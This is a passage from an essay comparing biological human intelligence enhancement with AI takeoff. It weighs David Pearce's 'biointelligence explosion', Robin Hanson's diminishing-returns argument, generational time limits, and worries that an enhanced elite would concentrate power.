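A deliberate pause could extend that period. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that in *AI 2040*, AI is paused at the level of top human experts, and the first signs of advances such as curing diseases and reversing ageing appear in the late 2030s. Under such a pause, enhancement researchers would have years of help from expert-level AI without a superintelligence. A child conceived with that help in 2035 would still be only four or five in 2040, so the main beneficiaries would be adults, if AI had found any enhancement that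 worked on them.

### Could biology have an explosion of its own?

An intelligence explosion requires feedback: each improvement must make the next one easier or faster. Most writers expect this feedback to come from software that redesigns itself. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce argued that people could also create it by rewriting their own genes.

Pearce looked to adults he called biohackers rather than to embryos. He thought gains passed down through generations would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to accumulate, which was "not a BioSingularity". He expected biohackers to start later this century by editing single genes in their own bodies, then clusters and eventually hundreds. They would also use stem cells to grow new brain tissue, and would simulate each change with narrow AI before making it. With their improved minds, they would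 design better edits and software, which would improve their minds again. Only a small fraction would need to understand the genome in detail, because everyone else could use simple tools built by the experts.

One of his own examples shows why this might go slowly. Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor called NR2B, and the mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who copied the change might then add a variant of another gene, SCN9A, to reduce the pain, but that edit could have side effects too. With 100 possible edits, there are 4,950 pairs that might interact and 161,700 groups of three.

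Pearce expected software to manage this complexity, but software needs reliable data. He acknowledged that randomised trials of such changes in long-lived humans would take decades and that formal trials might be impossible, partly because every person except an identical twin is genetically unique. He expected biohackers to experiment on themselves without permission instead. That would avoid regulatory delays, but the scattered results from single cases would often fail to show whether a change had worked, so they would not provide fast feedback. A biohacker who misjudged an edit also could not simply restore an earlier version of the brain.

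The economist Robin Hanson raised a more general doubt in 1998, in a reply to Vinge. People who expect an explosion, he wrote, tend to imagine an engineer who makes itself 1 per cent smarter, then does the same again a little faster, and they assume that the task stays equally hard. Suppose the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes 1 per cent less time because the engineer is 1 per cent more productive. The total time for infinitely many improvements is then

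1 + 1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … = 101 years,

so intelligence becomes infinite within 101 years. But if each improvement also requires 2 per cent more work than the one before, the second takes 1.02 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 1.01 years, the third takes longer still, and there is no explosion. The outcome depends entirely on whether ability or difficulty grows faster.

Hanson thought that further improvements usually get harder as people get better at making them. People learn the most valuable things first, so schooling eventually brings smaller returns. Average IQ scores rose steadily through the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made engineers far more productive for decades, yet chips did not improve at an accelerating rate, because designing them became harder. Pearce needed to establish that making designers smarter is enough to cause an intelligence explosion. These examples show that it is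 not, though they don't prove that every kind of improvement will slow down.

Inherited enhancement is also limited by the time it takes children to grow up. Suppose a new genetic method takes 20 years to develop, growing up takes 25, and each generation of enhanced scientists halves the next method's development time. The first cycle takes 45 years, the second 35, the third 30 and the fourth 27.5. No cycle can take less than 25 years, however capable the scientists become, so progress cannot run away within a few months as it might in software.

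Some sources of biological gain would also run out. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that natural selection can reduce the number of slightly harmful mutations only so far, and that stronger artificial selection could reduce it further. This might bring one large gain, but a genome has a limited number of harmful mutations. Later gains would need new brain designs, and researchers would have no living examples to copy.

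Pearce also preferred biology because he believed that digital computers are not conscious and that consciousness is essential to what he called full-spectrum superintelligence. If he is right, machines will never have some of the abilities he cares about. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance on cognitive tasks, and AI has advanced on many such tasks without anyone showing that it is conscious. An AI system could therefore cause a takeoff whether or not it is conscious.

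A biological intelligence explosion within a few years is therefore very unlikely. Slower progress is possible, with each generation having better tools and somewhat more able scientists. Pearce's most realistic suggestion may be that people and narrow AI would improve each other, although the AI could be copied and revised far more quickly than the people.

### A sinister elite?

Vinge worried in 1993 that amplified people would form a "rather sinister elite", a concern about both fairness and power. Wealthy families would have access first, as they already do to IVF. If their children earned more and bought stronger enhancements for their own children, the advantage could grow with each generation.

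How far this could go depends on how much the enhancement raises IQ. Suppose that 10 per cent of children receive it, that everyone else has an average IQ of 100, and that scores have the usual spread in both groups. The table shows what share of the people above each of two IQ thresholds would be enhanced.

| Average gain | Share of people above IQ 130 | Share of people above IQ 145 |
|---|---|---|
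| None | 10% | 10% |
| 7 points | 23% | 32% |
| 30 points | 71% | 93% |

People enhanced by 7 points would be overrepresented in the most demanding jobs but still a minority, whereas people enhanced by 30 points could take nearly all of those jobs. Present embryo selection therefore gives little support to Vinge's fear, but the methods that might affect an AI takeoff support it strongly.

Defenders of enhancement reply that prices usually fall, and that a government could pay for the treatment as it pays for schools. They add that other people would benefit from the discoveries enhanced scientists made. They also argue that children already start life with very unequal genes and schooling, so a public programme that offered enhancement first to those with the worst prospects could narrow the gaps. Pearce expected parents to compete to give their children advantages, which could quickly make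 enhancement common but would put pressure on parents who did not want it.

These replies address concerns about unfairness better than concerns about power. Treatment would still take 25 years to produce adults, so the first group would have a long lead even if the price fell to nothing soon after. Countries might also differ in their approach. Pearce called state-sponsored enhancement programmes a huge unknown and noted that China has a different historical memory from the West on such questions. A government might enhance its citizens for fear of falling behind, just as states compete over AI.

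Vinge's friend Mike Gannis had worried about people's evolutionary baggage. Pearce went further and considered human nature in its present form the greatest single threat to the future, citing the more than 100 million people whom men killed in the twentieth century. He wanted to alter moods and motives along with intelligence. That might produce a kinder elite, but somebody would have to decide which motives counted as improvements, and that person would hold the kind of power Vinge feared.

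In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, Francesco Cortese was more concerned about inequality between people and machines. Cortese argued that the safest course is to keep humans and AI roughly equal by amplifying people between successive generations of AI. This would prevent any machine from getting far ahead and, if everyone were amplified, would also prevent a human elite from forming.

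The plan is impractical if AI keeps advancing at anything like its present pace. Developers have recently produced a record-setting model every seven or eight weeks. At that rate, they would produce more than 160 in the 25 years that one generation of children takes to grow up. Waiting for the children would mean halting AI development for decades, which would be hard to enforce. A method that amplified adults' intelligence within weeks would be fast enough for the plan, but no such method exists.

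AI could concentrate power much faster than human enhancement, so unequal power is not a reason to prefer AI. A few companies already control the most advanced models, and whoever controlled a superintelligence could have a greater advantage than any group of gifted people. An enhanced elite would at least be many people with different loyalties, who would take decades to grow up and would be subject to the law in the meantime. Those decades would give other people time to respond, but they also make it unlikely that enhanced people will be ready if AI arrives soon.
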